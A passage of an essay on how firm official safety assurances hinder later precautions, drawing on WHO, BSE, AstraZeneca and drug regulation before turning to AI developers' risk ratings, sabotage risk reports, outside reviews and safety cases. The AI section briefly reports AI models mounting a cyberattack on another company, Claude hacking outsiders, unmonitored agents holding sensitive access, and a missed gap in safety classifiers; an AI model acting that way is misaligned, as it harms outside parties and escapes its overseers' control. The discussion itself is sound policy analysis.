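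WHO revised its position in small steps. In June 2020 it began, very tentatively, to accept that aerosols might matter, and in July it said it could not rule out aerosol spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. In April 2021 it stated on its website that people could catch the virus by inhaling aerosols, but it did not use the word "airborne" on the site until December 2021.

Peter Sandman's *Why Did It Take the World Health Organization So Long …?* (2022) gives five reasons for the delay. Three would have slowed WHO even if it had never sent the tweet. WHO sees its job as certifying what most experts agree on, and in early 2020 most experts were neglecting aerosols. It feared looking alarmist after warning about bird flu, SARS and MERS, none of which became a pandemic, and after politicians accused it of exaggerating the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009. It also chose its messages partly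 for their effect on behaviour, and may have thought that talk of an airborne virus would cause panic.

Sandman's other two reasons would make the tweet itself a partial cause of the inaction. Organisations find it hard to express uncertainty, and hard to admit that they have changed their minds, particularly if they sounded certain before. He adds that people who overstate their confidence tend to start believing their own overstatements and then resist contrary evidence. If so, a declaration can delay a precaution even when no one fears embarrassment, because the speaker no longer thinks the precaution is needed.

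Some evidence suggests that WHO's members disliked admitting mistakes. In 2005 Jody Lanard, Sandman's wife and colleague, drafted six guidelines for WHO on communicating during outbreaks. The member states adopted five and rejected the one about acknowledging and apologising for errors. Sandman also describes experts on advisory committees agreeing to repeat a mistaken statement to protect their credibility, but he is describing such committees in general and cites no minutes from WHO.

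Part of the argument was about the meaning of "airborne." According to Scientific American's *A Fight About Viruses in the Air Is Finally Over*, health officials reserved the term for particles of five microns or less, a limit with no basis in modern science. Officials who used that definition could accept that people caught the virus from nearby breath and still deny that it was airborne.

WHO's slow revision shows that institutions can stick to a mistaken statement for reasons other than protecting an industry, but it does not show that the tweet caused the delay. Officials' belief in droplet transmission would explain both the tweet and the lack of advice on ventilation. That belief explains the first few months better than it explains 2021, when WHO had already accepted that aerosols might matter but still changed its wording only gradually.

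### The age limits on the AstraZeneca vaccine

British policy on the AstraZeneca vaccine in 2021 is a counterexample, because the authorities added a precaution soon after a firm assurance. In March several European countries suspended the vaccine after reports of blood clots. On 18 March the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, told a press conference that the vaccine was safe. On 7 April the government's vaccine advisers, the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation, said that healthy adults under 30 should preferably have a different one.

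By then the medicines regulator knew of 79 cases of rare clots with low platelet counts, 19 of them fatal, after about 20 million doses, or about 4 cases per million. Jonathan Van-Tam, England's deputy chief medical officer, described the new advice as a "course correction". The officials showed charts from the Winton Centre comparing the vaccine's serious harms with the intensive care admissions it would prevent, by age and by how common the virus was. When little virus was circulating, the vaccine would seriously harm 1.1 in every 100,000 people in their twenties and keep 0.8 out of intensive care over 16 weeks. For people in their sixties, the figures were 0.2 and 14.1. On 7 May the committee extended its advice to people under 40, provided another vaccine was available and switching caused no delay.

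Public confidence hardly changed after the April announcement. In a YouGov poll soon afterwards, 75% of Britons thought the AstraZeneca vaccine was safe, compared with 77% in March. By the end of July nearly nine in ten British adults had received a first dose of a vaccine, but only about two-thirds of people aged 18 to 29 in England had. Nobody knows what uptake would have been without the age limits, and young people had less to fear from the virus in any case.

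The case shows that a categorical declaration does not always prevent a later precaution, but this precaution was easier to take than most. Britain had other vaccines to offer. The charts supported a particular age cutoff, so restricting the vaccine for one group did not lead naturally to a demand to ban it. MAFF officials had no comparable stopping point when they considered spinal cords, nerves and lymph nodes. The harm also appeared within weeks, and other countries had already set age limits, so saying nothing would soon have become embarrassing.

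Johnson had given the simplest assurance, that the vaccine was safe, but other people announced the change in advice. The regulator had been saying that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, which could remain true for most people after the advice changed for some. This might mean that graded statements made the revision easier, or that independent experts find it easier than politicians to change course, but this case is not enough to tell which.

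### The cases that nobody studies

BSE, Fukushima and infected blood became well known because they ended in disaster. Official inquiries then obtained the internal papers. When an official calls something safe and is right, or is wrong but corrects the mistake in time, there is usually no inquiry and few people remember it.

Studying only the cases that led to inquiries can make declarations appear to cause delay even when they don't. Suppose 50 products that officials declared safe turn out to be harmful. Suppose also that officials are slow to act on half of all harmful products, whether or not they have declared them safe. They will then act late on 25 of the 50 and promptly on the other 25. If only the late cases lead to inquiries, historians will have 25 reports, each describing a firm declaration followed by a harmful delay, though in this example the declarations made no difference.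 To find that out, a researcher would also need to look at the 25 products that officials dealt with promptly, and at harmful products that nobody had declared safe.

The European Environment Agency's first collection of case studies, which includes van Zwanenberg and Millstone's chapter on BSE, contained only hazards that authorities had acted on too late. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precautions but received none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner searched more thoroughly for the second collection, in 2013. Their chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, reports 88 cases that somebody had described as an unnecessary regulation or scare.

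They counted a case as a regulatory false alarm only if a government had imposed a measure and scientists later had at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. Four cases qualified:

- the planting of extra maize in the United States in 1971, in case a crop disease returned
- the American decision in 1977 to require a warning label on saccharin, an artificial sweetener
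- the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976
- American regulators' reluctance to allow the irradiation of food.

Hansen and Tickner thought the risk was real in about a third of the 88 cases, and in another third the science was unsettled. The rest were mostly alarms that had led to no regulation, hazards that were harmful in some other way, and precautions that created new risks. They conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precautions.

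Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, had already criticised an earlier version of the count. He welcomed the attempt to measure false alarms, but objected that the criteria treated many highly uncertain risks as real. For example, the researchers had treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic estimates as true values, and an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the danger from dioxins was real. He argued that such criteria might have caused them to miss false alarms.

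The result also depends on the undecided cases. Four out of 88 is less than 5%, but if half of the undecided third turned out to be harmless, the total would rise to about 19, or more than a fifth. The list began with cases critics had complained about, so neither figure measures how often precautions in general are unnecessary.

Hansen and Tickner's treatment of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine matters more for judging safety declarations than the total number of false alarms. They leave the vaccine out of that count of needless regulations because governments never restricted it. Health agencies around the world kept strongly recommending it, and large studies showed that they were right. The case would count as a success in a tally of firm safety assurances, but neither volume was designed to collect such cases.

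### The case for firm reassurance

The MMR vaccine provides an argument for firm statements of safety. Vaccination rates in Britain fell after a small study in 1998 suggested a link between the vaccine and autism, although large studies found no link and ten of the small study's authors later withdrew their support for its findings. If the government had restricted the vaccine as a precaution, or had emphasized what science could not rule out, it might have frightened more parents and exposed more children to measles.

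Acting on an alarm can also do direct harm. In January 1976 a new strain of flu infected twelve soldiers at an American army base, and one died. It resembled the virus behind the pandemic of 1918–1919, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population and committed $135 million to producing the vaccine. About 40 million people had the injection. The epidemic never came, and the campaign caused some deaths. Officials committed to an alarm can overlook intermediate measures too. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but the committee never properly discussed this.

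Even the assurances about British beef look less reckless in hindsight. vCJD, the fatal brain disease linked to infected beef, has killed 178 people in the United Kingdom, or about 3 in every million. The Prime Minister called the AstraZeneca vaccine safe, and it seriously harmed around 11 in every million 25-year-olds who had it. If a minister had warned in 1990 that beef might give people such a disease, without being able to say how many, the warning could have ruined thousands of farmers over a risk that most people would accept.

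That argument is only partly convincing. The death toll might have been higher without the feed ban and the offal ban, and ministers in 1990 had no basis for a figure as low as 3 in a million. A vaccine protects the people who accept its risks, while beef has plenty of substitutes. Above all, the low toll supports a statement that the risk was probably small, which SEAC's advice would have allowed, but not the claim that there was no risk.

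The choice between firm and graded wording depends on how often firm statements prove wrong. Let p be the chance that a product declared safe turns out to be harmful, L the extra harm from delay if firm wording makes a correction harder, and A the extra alarm that firm wording prevents when the product is harmless. Firm wording is better if (1 − p)A is greater than pL. If 5% of such declarations are wrong, A must be more than a nineteenth of L. Because most safety declarations are probably true, even a modest calming effect could justify firm wording.

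But A includes only alarm that a well-written graded statement would not have prevented, and the experiments on trust suggest that the amount is often close to zero. It would be larger for subjects like vaccines and autism, where researchers have searched thoroughly for a harm and campaigners are exaggerating the risk.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Officials' refusal of a free precaution does not by itself show that an earlier declaration of safety caused the refusal. A ministry that had never made such a declaration would also refuse if it expected the announcement of the precaution to frighten customers. A good test has to compare precautions that would cause the same alarm and cost the same amount, but follow different statements about safety.

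Researchers could test whether the declaration causes the inaction by running an experiment with working officials. Each would read about the same product, new evidence and cheap precaution. Half would learn that their agency had called the product safe, and the other half that it had described the risk as low but uncertain. If the first half rejected the precaution more often, the declaration would be the cause. The result would probably understate the effect, because the officials would not be risking their own careers.

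Internal papers can also help show that a declaration caused inaction, if officials name the earlier statement as their reason for holding back. The clearest example so far is Tom Sackville's letter asking Scotland to delay its search for people with hepatitis C. But if an institution also refuses precautions that contradict nothing it has said, as Britain did over feed exports, then something other than its earlier statements explains those refusals.

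Reforms could also help test whether the declaration causes the inaction, but the British reform changed too much at once. After March 1996 SEAC became more independent. When it advised on beef sold on the bone, it set out the likely consequences of each option and left the decision to ministers. The new Food Standards Agency then took over responsibilities from MAFF. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone think policy became more precautionary partly because it became more open. It might equally have changed because a different body was in charge, or because ministers had just seen what happened to their predecessors.

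The best way to avoid selection bias would be to start with the safety statements instead of the disasters. A researcher could collect every safety assurance that a group of regulators issued in one year, grade each for how categorical it was, and follow the products for 20 years. Most products would prove harmless, so the sample would have to be large. For the harmful ones, the researcher could compare how long each regulator waited between the first serious evidence and the first precaution. If regulators that had issued qualified assurances were just as slow as those that had issued categorical ones, governments would do better to change who makes the decisions than to change the wording.

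## How to state safety so that policy can still change

An official can tell people that a product is acceptably safe and still leave room to tighten the rules later. To do that, the statement needs to set out:

- the uses and people it covers
- the evidence behind it, with a date
- the residual risk, as a number or range if possible
- the conditions it depends on
- the findings that would change it
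- the measure that would follow
- the date of the next review.

No regulator uses exactly this list, but each item addresses a difficulty that came up over beef, nuclear power or infected blood.

### Rewriting "British beef is perfectly safe"

John Gummer told MPs on 7 June 1990 that British beef was "perfectly safe". With the information the government had that day, he could have said:

> On the evidence we have on 7 June 1990, we think the risk of catching BSE from British beef is small, but we cannot put a number on it or say that it is zero. Vets have confirmed more than 13,000 cases in cattle. We know of no human case, but an illness of this kind could take decades to appear. Our view of the risk applies to steaks, joints and other cuts of meat. Products made with mechanically recovered meat may carry a higher risk because they can contain nervous tissue. Our view also depends on farmers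 reporting sick cattle and on slaughterhouses removing the brain, spinal cord and other listed organs. Some infected tissue could still reach food. Preventing that entirely would mean destroying most of the national herd, and we do not think the risk justifies it. From next month, workers must take the meat off a cow's head before they split the skull. Inspectors will visit slaughterhouses without warning, and laboratories will examine the brains of 3,000 apparently healthy cattle. If more than 5% of slaughterhouses break the rules, or more than three of the brains show signs of BSE, we will ban mechanically recovered meat. We will publish the results and review this statement by 7 December.

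The facts in this version were all available at the time. The promises, thresholds and dates are invented.

Gummer's statement that beef was safe covered everything from fillet steak to the cheapest burger. If the government makes separate statements about cuts of meat and mechanically recovered meat, it can restrict one without contradicting what it said about the other. Age limits on the AstraZeneca vaccine similarly allowed governments to restrict its use in some age groups without contradicting what they had said about its safety for others.

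The number of cases matters because it was already exceeding the government's forecast. Hansard (1990) records the opposition spokesman David Clark pointing out that ministers had accepted a forecast of 350 to 400 cases a month, and 17,000 to 20,000 in all. The latest two months had averaged about 900. At that rate, the total would pass 20,000 within eight months. Anyone with a dated statement that included the forecast could have seen that it needed revising.

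The rewritten statement makes clear that nobody in 1990 could put a number on the risk to people. It also gives the government's reason for accepting some risk, which "perfectly safe" did not. The BSE Inquiry, as quoted on EMFs.info, a website about electromagnetic fields, described a standard that would have helped here. Authorities weigh how much a measure would reduce the risk against its cost, and aim for a risk "As Low As Reasonably Practicable". A government that follows this standard can adopt a cheap precaution and refuse an expensive one without contradicting itself.

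Stating the conditions would have helped the government's own scientists. According to Farmers Weekly's *Government 'misled' scientists over BSE controls*, David Tyrrell, SEAC's first chairman, prepared to tell the Inquiry that the scientists had been misled into endorsing the assurances of 1990. They believed that the controls kept high-risk material out of food, and realised only in 1995 that slaughterhouses often ignored the controls. If the government had said publicly that its assurances depended on compliance, somebody would have had a reason to check whether slaughterhouses were complying.

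The sample of 3,000 comes from the rule of three. If none of the brains showed signs of BSE, the government could be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 apparently healthy cattle had a detectable infection. The true infection rate would be higher, because examining the brain misses early infections. Clark said that Tyrrell's committee had specifically recommended random sampling, and that Gummer had declined because it was not a priority.

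Naming the next measure in advance should make a safety declaration easier to reverse. A ban on recovered meat would then follow a published plan and look less like an admission of error. The plan might also have eased MAFF's fear that one control would lead to demands for another, because it would have specified the next control and what had to happen first. But a ministry that dislikes the next measure has a reason to stop looking for the evidence that would require it, so the inspectors and laboratories should answer to somebody else.

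A plan like this can also become an excuse for waiting. The European Environment Agency found that in many of its case studies, adequate information about a hazard existed well before regulators acted decisively, and it warns against "paralysis by analysis". The rewritten statement therefore changes the order of work on cattle heads immediately, because the change costs almost nothing and is worth making even if the risk turns out to be tiny. A trigger makes sense only for a measure whose cost is not justified by current evidence.

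The review date is meant to prevent the statement from being used once the evidence no longer supports it, as the line about the "best treatment available" was for some twenty years. Ministers would have to look at the results before repeating the assurance in December.

This version would probably have reduced beef sales somewhat, especially of burgers and sausages, and newspapers would have quoted "we cannot say that it is zero". Although it would have been harder to say in June 1990, it would have been much easier to revise in September, when scientists infected a pig with BSE.

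### Beef on the bone

SEAC's advice of December 1997 had several of these parts. Scientists had fed cattle large doses of infected material and found BSE in the dorsal root ganglia, clusters of nerve cells inside the backbone that stay with the bone when a butcher cuts the meat away. There were signs of it in bone marrow too. The animals showed infection only after the age of 30 months, and Britain already kept cattle that old out of food. Jack Cunningham, then Agriculture Minister, told MPs that SEAC thought the risk very small and had suggested three possible courses of action, which Hansard (1997) lists:

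- publish the findings and let consumers decide for themselves
- ban the sale of beef on the bone from cattle over six months old
- have officials supervise the boning of cattle slaughtered between 24 and 30 months old.

SEAC also estimated, on pessimistic assumptions, a 95% chance that eating beef on the bone would cause no cases of vCJD in 1998 and a 5% chance that it would cause one, as the Conservative spokesman Michael Jack told the Commons in Hansard's *Beef Bones Regulations* (1998). In a written answer in Hansard (1997), Cunningham put the typical person's exposure in 1997 at about a billionth of the dose that would cause disease in half the people who received it. If risk is proportional to dose, this implies about 0.03 expected cases in a population of 58 million, which roughly agrees with SEAC's figure. SEAC's estimate covered only beef eaten in 1998, and another minister explained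 in Hansard (1997) that the risk should fall in later years as the disease declined in cattle.

Cunningham chose the ban on beef on the bone. He announced it the day after SEAC met, and it took effect on 16 December, less than two weeks later. The offal ban of 1989 had come nine months after the Southwood committee reported. The contrast is only weak evidence that graded advice makes revision easier, because much else had changed. Labour had been in office for seven months and had no old assurances about beef to protect. Twenty-two people had died of vCJD, and any minister who ignored SEAC would have been in serious trouble.

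Cunningham also still used the word "safe", telling MPs that there was a very small risk and that he had no doubt British beef was safe to eat. But when a Conservative MP asked him to confirm that no beef eaten in the past 18 months could have transmitted the disease, he refused, saying that "that guarantee cannot exist". He seems to have used "safe" to mean that the risk was acceptable. Because he stated the risk alongside the assurance, the ban did not contradict what he had said.

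### Why the ban went further than the risk seemed to justify

The ban followed from a rule that earlier governments had set. According to Hansard, Jeff Rooker, a junior agriculture minister, told the Commons in February 1998 that governments since 1989 had always removed from human food any tissue in which scientists had identified BSE. The Chief Medical Officer, Kenneth Calman, also said he would be very concerned if such tissue were knowingly left in food. Because the rule specified which finding would lead to which measure, tightening the policy was almost automatic.

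The rule ignored the size of the risk. As experiments became more sensitive, scientists could find smaller traces of infection, and each discovery would require another ban. According to *The long wait for beef on the bone* (Tasker, 1999), beef on the bone made up about 5% of beef sales, worth £140 million a year. If the ban cost shoppers and the trade even a tenth of that, and prevented an expected 0.05 cases in 1998, it cost £280 million for each case prevented. A better trigger would have specified a level of risk, or a cost per case, as well as a finding.

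Rooker had reasonable arguments for the ban. Shoppers could not tell which bones were infected, or whether a manufacturer had cooked a ready meal on the bone, so publishing the facts would not have let everyone choose. Cooking does not destroy the infection. Nobody knew the incubation period of vCJD, and the number of cases might still have risen sharply. Scientists advising the European Commission also proposed keeping these ganglia out of food if they came from cattle over 12 months old, except in countries free of BSE.

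Few people were persuaded. The government gave the public and the trade until 12 December to comment. Only 7 of the 104 replies supported the ban, according to a BBC programme that the Liberal Democrat Charles Kennedy cited in the Commons. The House of Lords voted against the ban by 207 to 97. Birmingham's chief food safety officer told Jack that his department ranked its work by risk and would not enforce the ban unless somebody complained. Farmers Weekly's *PM backs Cunningham over beef on the bone* (1998) reports that a Scottish judge dismissed the prosecution of a hotelier in April 1998.

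The new precaution does not seem to have frightened shoppers. Kennedy said they stocked up on beef on the bone in the days before the ban. The figures may have reassured them, or they may have been tired of warnings about beef. Kennedy was a politician arguing against the ban, and there is no survey to check his account against.

### Why it took two years to lift

In May 1998, SEAC's chairman, John Pattison, saw a strong case for ending the beef-on-bone ban soon (Farmers Weekly, *SEAC sees end to beef-on-bone ban*, 1998). SEAC reviewed its estimate that November, and the government published the result (Hansard, 1998). In January 1999, the new Chief Medical Officer, Liam Donaldson, judged the danger close to zero but still advised against lifting the ban (Farmers Weekly, *Beef-on-bone ban ‘must stay’*, 1999). The next month, the government's Chief Scientific Adviser, Robert May, said on the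 radio that there was "not much of a case" for the ban (Farmers Weekly, *T-bone ban lacks science, says adviser*, 1999). The government lifted it after the UK's four chief medical officers gave joint advice on 30 November 1999, based on new estimates from Oxford epidemiologists (Hansard, 1999).

These advisers largely agreed about the risk but disagreed about how small it had to be, because the government had never said. Rooker had promised a review as cases declined, and Prime Minister Tony Blair said the ban must stay until there was evidence that the threat was receding, but neither gave a figure. A member of the House of Lords asked whether the Chief Medical Officer's advice would have changed if SEAC had expected two, one or no infected animals to enter the food supply in 1998. The government answered, in Hansard, that the officer based his advice on the available evidence "rather than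 theoretical speculation".

That was a poor answer, because a threshold is a decision about what to do with future evidence, and it is easier to agree on before anyone knows which side the evidence will support. A government can still abandon a published threshold, but doing so is politically difficult, and the law can make it more so. If the regulations had expired after a year unless Parliament renewed them, ministers would have had to defend the ban against SEAC's new estimate. A similar rule could help with safety assurances by making a product's approval lapse unless someone reviews it.

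### Openness at two food agencies

The Food Standards Agency took over responsibility for food safety in April 2000. That October its chairman, John Krebs, responded to the BSE Inquiry's report by promising that the Agency would never withhold vital information about food risks. He said that "when there is uncertainty and risk, we say so", and that the Agency's research and advice were open to scrutiny, Just Food reports. The board planned to discuss the Inquiry's report at a public meeting. This kind of openness would make it harder for officials to soften a scientific paper in private, as they did with SEAC's paper in 1990.

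Under the government's plans, the Agency would also have to keep its actions proportionate to the risk, consider costs as well as benefits, and avoid over-regulation. A Conservative MP, David Curry, read this out during the debate on beef bones and asked how such an agency could ever ban beef on the bone. Rooker replied that a proper decision would be possible once somebody knew the incubation period of vCJD.

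Krebs's pledge shows what the Agency intended but is little evidence of how it behaved. The Agency later reviewed the rule against eating cattle over 30 months old, which the government replaced with a system of testing in 2005. This was a weak test of the pledge because the change relaxed the rule, so the Agency did not have to admit that anything was more dangerous than people had thought.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has given more specific instructions for expressing doubt. Its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) gives separate advice to the scientists who assess a risk and the staff who explain it, and distinguishes three audiences by how much they know. EFSA also defines terms by probability ranges. For example, "likely" means a probability between 66% and 90%, and "very unlikely" means between 5% and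 10%.

Giving a numerical range partly answers the objection that qualified statements are too vague to act on. "There may be some risk" doesn't help a parent or a slaughterhouse manager decide what to do, and the experiment with COVID-19 statistics found that vague doubt also reduces trust more than a range does. However, *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) found that people thought an unemployment figure about equally uncertain whether its range was narrow or wide. Officials therefore cannot rely on a wide range to convey that they know very little. They also need to say in words what the range means for policy.

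EFSA's *Communicating scientific uncertainty* presents the guidance as a way to make the agency's advice more transparent and clearer to decision-makers. Hart and colleagues drew on published research and two EFSA studies, and used their judgement where evidence was missing. None of this tests whether governments revise policies sooner when the advice they receive follows the guidance.

### Drug regulators' graded measures

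Drug regulators have the most practice at revising safety judgements. They approve a medicine for a specific use in specific patients because they judge that its benefits outweigh its risks, and they expect to learn more once millions of people take it. In the European Union and Britain, a black triangle on the leaflet marks medicines that regulators are watching especially closely, which gives patients some warning that the safety judgement may change.

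If a new risk appears after a drug is approved, the American regulator, the FDA, can choose from increasingly strict measures. It can change the label's wording or add a boxed warning, the most prominent kind. It can restrict supply, for example by allowing only certain doctors to prescribe the drug or only certain patients to receive it. It can also seek to have the drug withdrawn.

The FDA tightened its controls on rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug sold as Avandia, in steps and then partly relaxed them. In 2007 it added boxed warnings about heart failure and reduced blood supply to the heart. In 2010 it restricted the drug largely to patients whose diabetes other medicines could not control. It removed most of the restrictions in 2013, after experts re-examined a large trial and found no increase in heart attacks compared with standard treatment.

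The FDA never had to retract a claim that rosiglitazone was harmless, because it had never made one. It only had to say that the balance of benefit and risk had changed for some patients. This is probably the best example of a system in which small revisions are routine, but it doesn't prove that the wording made them easier. Revisions may also have been easier because the FDA has legal powers over labels, it has staff who monitor side effects, and patients had other diabetes drugs available. European regulators also judge benefits against risks, but they suspended the drug in 2010, so graded language does not determine which measure a regulator will choose.

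Starting with mild measures and moving to stronger ones can also let a regulator appear to be acting while the danger continues. In 1998 the FDA strengthened its warnings on cisapride, a heartburn drug that could disturb the heart's rhythm, and told doctors not to give it to patients who had certain illnesses or took certain other medicines. Doctors went on prescribing it to such patients at almost the same rate, and the manufacturer ended ordinary sales in the United States in 2000. When regulators choose a mild measure, they should therefore say how they will check that it works and what they will do if it doesn't.

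### When a plain "safe" is justified

Full statements like the one about beef would be tiresome to read on every carton of milk. A plain "safe" is also better when people need a quick instruction. Once a water company has repaired a burst main and tested the supply, it should say the water is safe to drink. Anyone who wants the test results can look them up.

An official can reasonably call something safe without qualification if researchers have looked hard for the harm, using methods that would probably have found it, and if nearly everyone would accept the remaining risk. The claim that vaccines do not cause autism meets both conditions. Qualifying it can spread unwarranted fear, as the CDC's revised page seems to have done. Officials can guard against this by asking anyone who raises a doubt how large the undetected harm could be and what evidence suggests that it exists.

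Nobody had looked very hard for harm from beef in 1990, but Calman later defended the word "safe" at the BSE Inquiry. He said he had meant free from unacceptable risk, and that nobody expects a safe driver never to have an accident, according to Farmers Weekly's *Safe beef ‘did not mean zero risk’*.

That definition is sensible and close to the one specialists use. But the safety of beef depended on what happened inside slaughterhouses, which is harder to check than a driver's record. Calman had endorsed advertisements for beef that appeared as late as December 1995, and he told the Inquiry that he had seriously doubted at the time whether the controls were keeping infected material out of food. Even by his own definition, he was justified only in saying that beef was safe if those controls were working.

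## Statements about the safety of AI

Unlike the British ministers who said beef carried no risk, the companies that build the most capable AI models seldom deny all risk, and the most sweeping recent denial came from a politician. Several of the companies' chief executives warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, and in formal statements the companies tend to rate the risk or attach conditions to it.

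### President Trump's "hoax"

On 14 September 2026, Donald Trump wrote on social media that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX". He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he was responding to calls for more government oversight from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Two months earlier, OpenAI's models had carried out a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face.

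Taken literally, the post denies every danger from AI, so by the all-or-nothing argument any later federal safeguard would amount to an admission of danger. But Trump began to qualify the post within hours. CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* quotes him telling a conference by phone that day that "we have to be a little bit careful". Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* reports that the next day the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, explained that the hoax was the idea that everyone would be dead in ten years. The Washington Examiner reported on 4 October that Trump had announced an AI task force. Reuters reported that in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

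Trump softened his position despite the denial, perhaps because few people had seen it as a carefully reached conclusion. The denial also doesn't explain his resistance to regulation, which began earlier. He revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight in 2025, and he argues that constraints would help China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November, after his remark about guardrails, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

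### Anthropic's risk ratings

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes graded statements about the safety of its models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models might act on goals their developers did not intend (misalignment) and so contribute to a catastrophe. They judged this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the claim covered only two named models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and future models within a stated scope.

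In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic also revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons, after finding a gap it had missed for eleven months in the classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also covers an instance of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic could publish all this without retracting a claim that its models were safe, because its rating had never amounted to such a claim.

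The revision may also have been easy because the words are so vague. If a catastrophe would kill 10 million people, a 1 in 100 chance of it means 100,000 expected deaths, and a 1 in a million chance means 10. Someone could call either chance "low". The European Food Safety Authority attaches percentages to such words for this reason.

In May 2026 an outside review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported a "very low" rating for the danger from AI that automates research and development. In October METR reviewed the new "low" rating for misalignment. Its best guess was that the rating was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited rather than because of safeguards or training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

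METR's reason for agreeing affects how long the rating will last. Risk that is low because of strong safeguards might stay low as the models improve, but if it is low because the models can't yet do much harm, each more capable model weakens the case for the rating.

Anthropic has also had to walk back a firmer statement. In a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders, the company blamed a misconfiguration and said the incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints about the company by the critic Nathan Calvin, which includes this episode. The letter explained particular incidents and was not a general declaration of safety, but it shows that a company that usually qualifies its claims can still be too definite when it has to explain an accident.

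### Safeguards adopted on suspicion

In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to a model without proof that it was dangerous. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic would introduce stricter protections if a model passed a certain level of ability, such as being able to help people make dangerous weapons. Anthropic (2026), the company's account of its later changes to the policy, says that some models had clearly approached a threshold but that the company could not tell whether they had passed it.

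OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025. According to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, it treated the new product as highly capable in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

These cases are nearly the opposite of MAFF's refusal to change how workers handled cattle heads. The companies had said in advance which findings would lead to which measures, so the new safeguards followed a published rule and did not contradict an assurance. But the measures were fairly easy to take. The product stays on sale while classifiers block some answers, and Anthropic describes the cost to its business as reasonable, so companies that had made no promises might have done the same.

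More evidence did not quickly settle how risky Anthropic's models were. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models were also available by the time such studies finished, so the company might still lack proof today even if it had waited for it.

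### How a safety case limits a claim

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Engineers have long written them for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. Most consist of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims developers can make about AI. Their examples, slightly shortened here, show how much each claim covers. The last column gives one event that would invalidate each claim.

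| Type of claim | Example | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | The system is acceptably safe for summarising documents in approved company settings | Staff use it to make decisions |
| Marginal | The system is at least as safe as the previous version on relevant tests | The previous version turns out to be unsafe |
| Constrained | The system is safe with text from internal sources, used by authorised employees | Somebody connects it to outside email |
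| Envelope-constrained | The system is safe within tested limits, and halts or hands over to a person outside them | The system fails to notice that it has left those limits |
| Capability-limited | The system cannot connect to the internet | An update adds web access |

Even the "absolute" claim names a use and a setting, unlike "British beef is perfectly safe".

A good claim also needs a threshold. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, separate descriptive statements, such as a test score, from normative ones, such as the conclusion that a model is safe enough. "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts" is descriptive. If people send the model 100,000 harmful prompts a month, it answers 6,000 of them, and the score doesn't show whether that is acceptable. The developer has to say what rate it would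 accept and why.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also list the evidence that an outsider would need to check such a claim. For a refusal rate, that evidence includes the prompts, the rules for judging the answers and the exact version of the model. They argue that developers share the least evidence for their most consequential claims. For example, a company can say that outside experts found that its model gave no serious help with biological weapons, without publishing how the experts tested the model or what would have counted as serious. Some of that material is dangerous to publish, so they propose that approved reviewers examine it confidentially, and that the developer make a weaker claim if that is impossible.

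Lee and colleagues found that safety cases for AI often lack these parts. Many compare a system with a baseline without stating whether anyone has shown the baseline to be safe. At most a tenth of the studies link the claims to monitoring the system in use, which is how a developer would learn that a condition had failed.

Comparing each version of an AI system only with the previous one can also hide a gradual increase in risk. Suppose a developer's tests cannot detect a 10% increase in risk, and each new version is 10% riskier than the one before. Each version passes as "at least as safe", but after ten versions the risk is 2.6 times the original. Comparing every version with a fixed standard would avoid this.

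### Why claims about AI go out of date

Safety cases for aircraft assume that the aircraft stays the same. Manufacturers freeze the software once regulators have certified it, and must go back to the regulator if they change it. AI developers, by contrast, retrain their models, connect them to new tools and replace them within months. A hospital or bank that builds a product on another company's model may not learn that the model has changed. Lee and colleagues point out that evidence about the old version may no longer apply after such a change.

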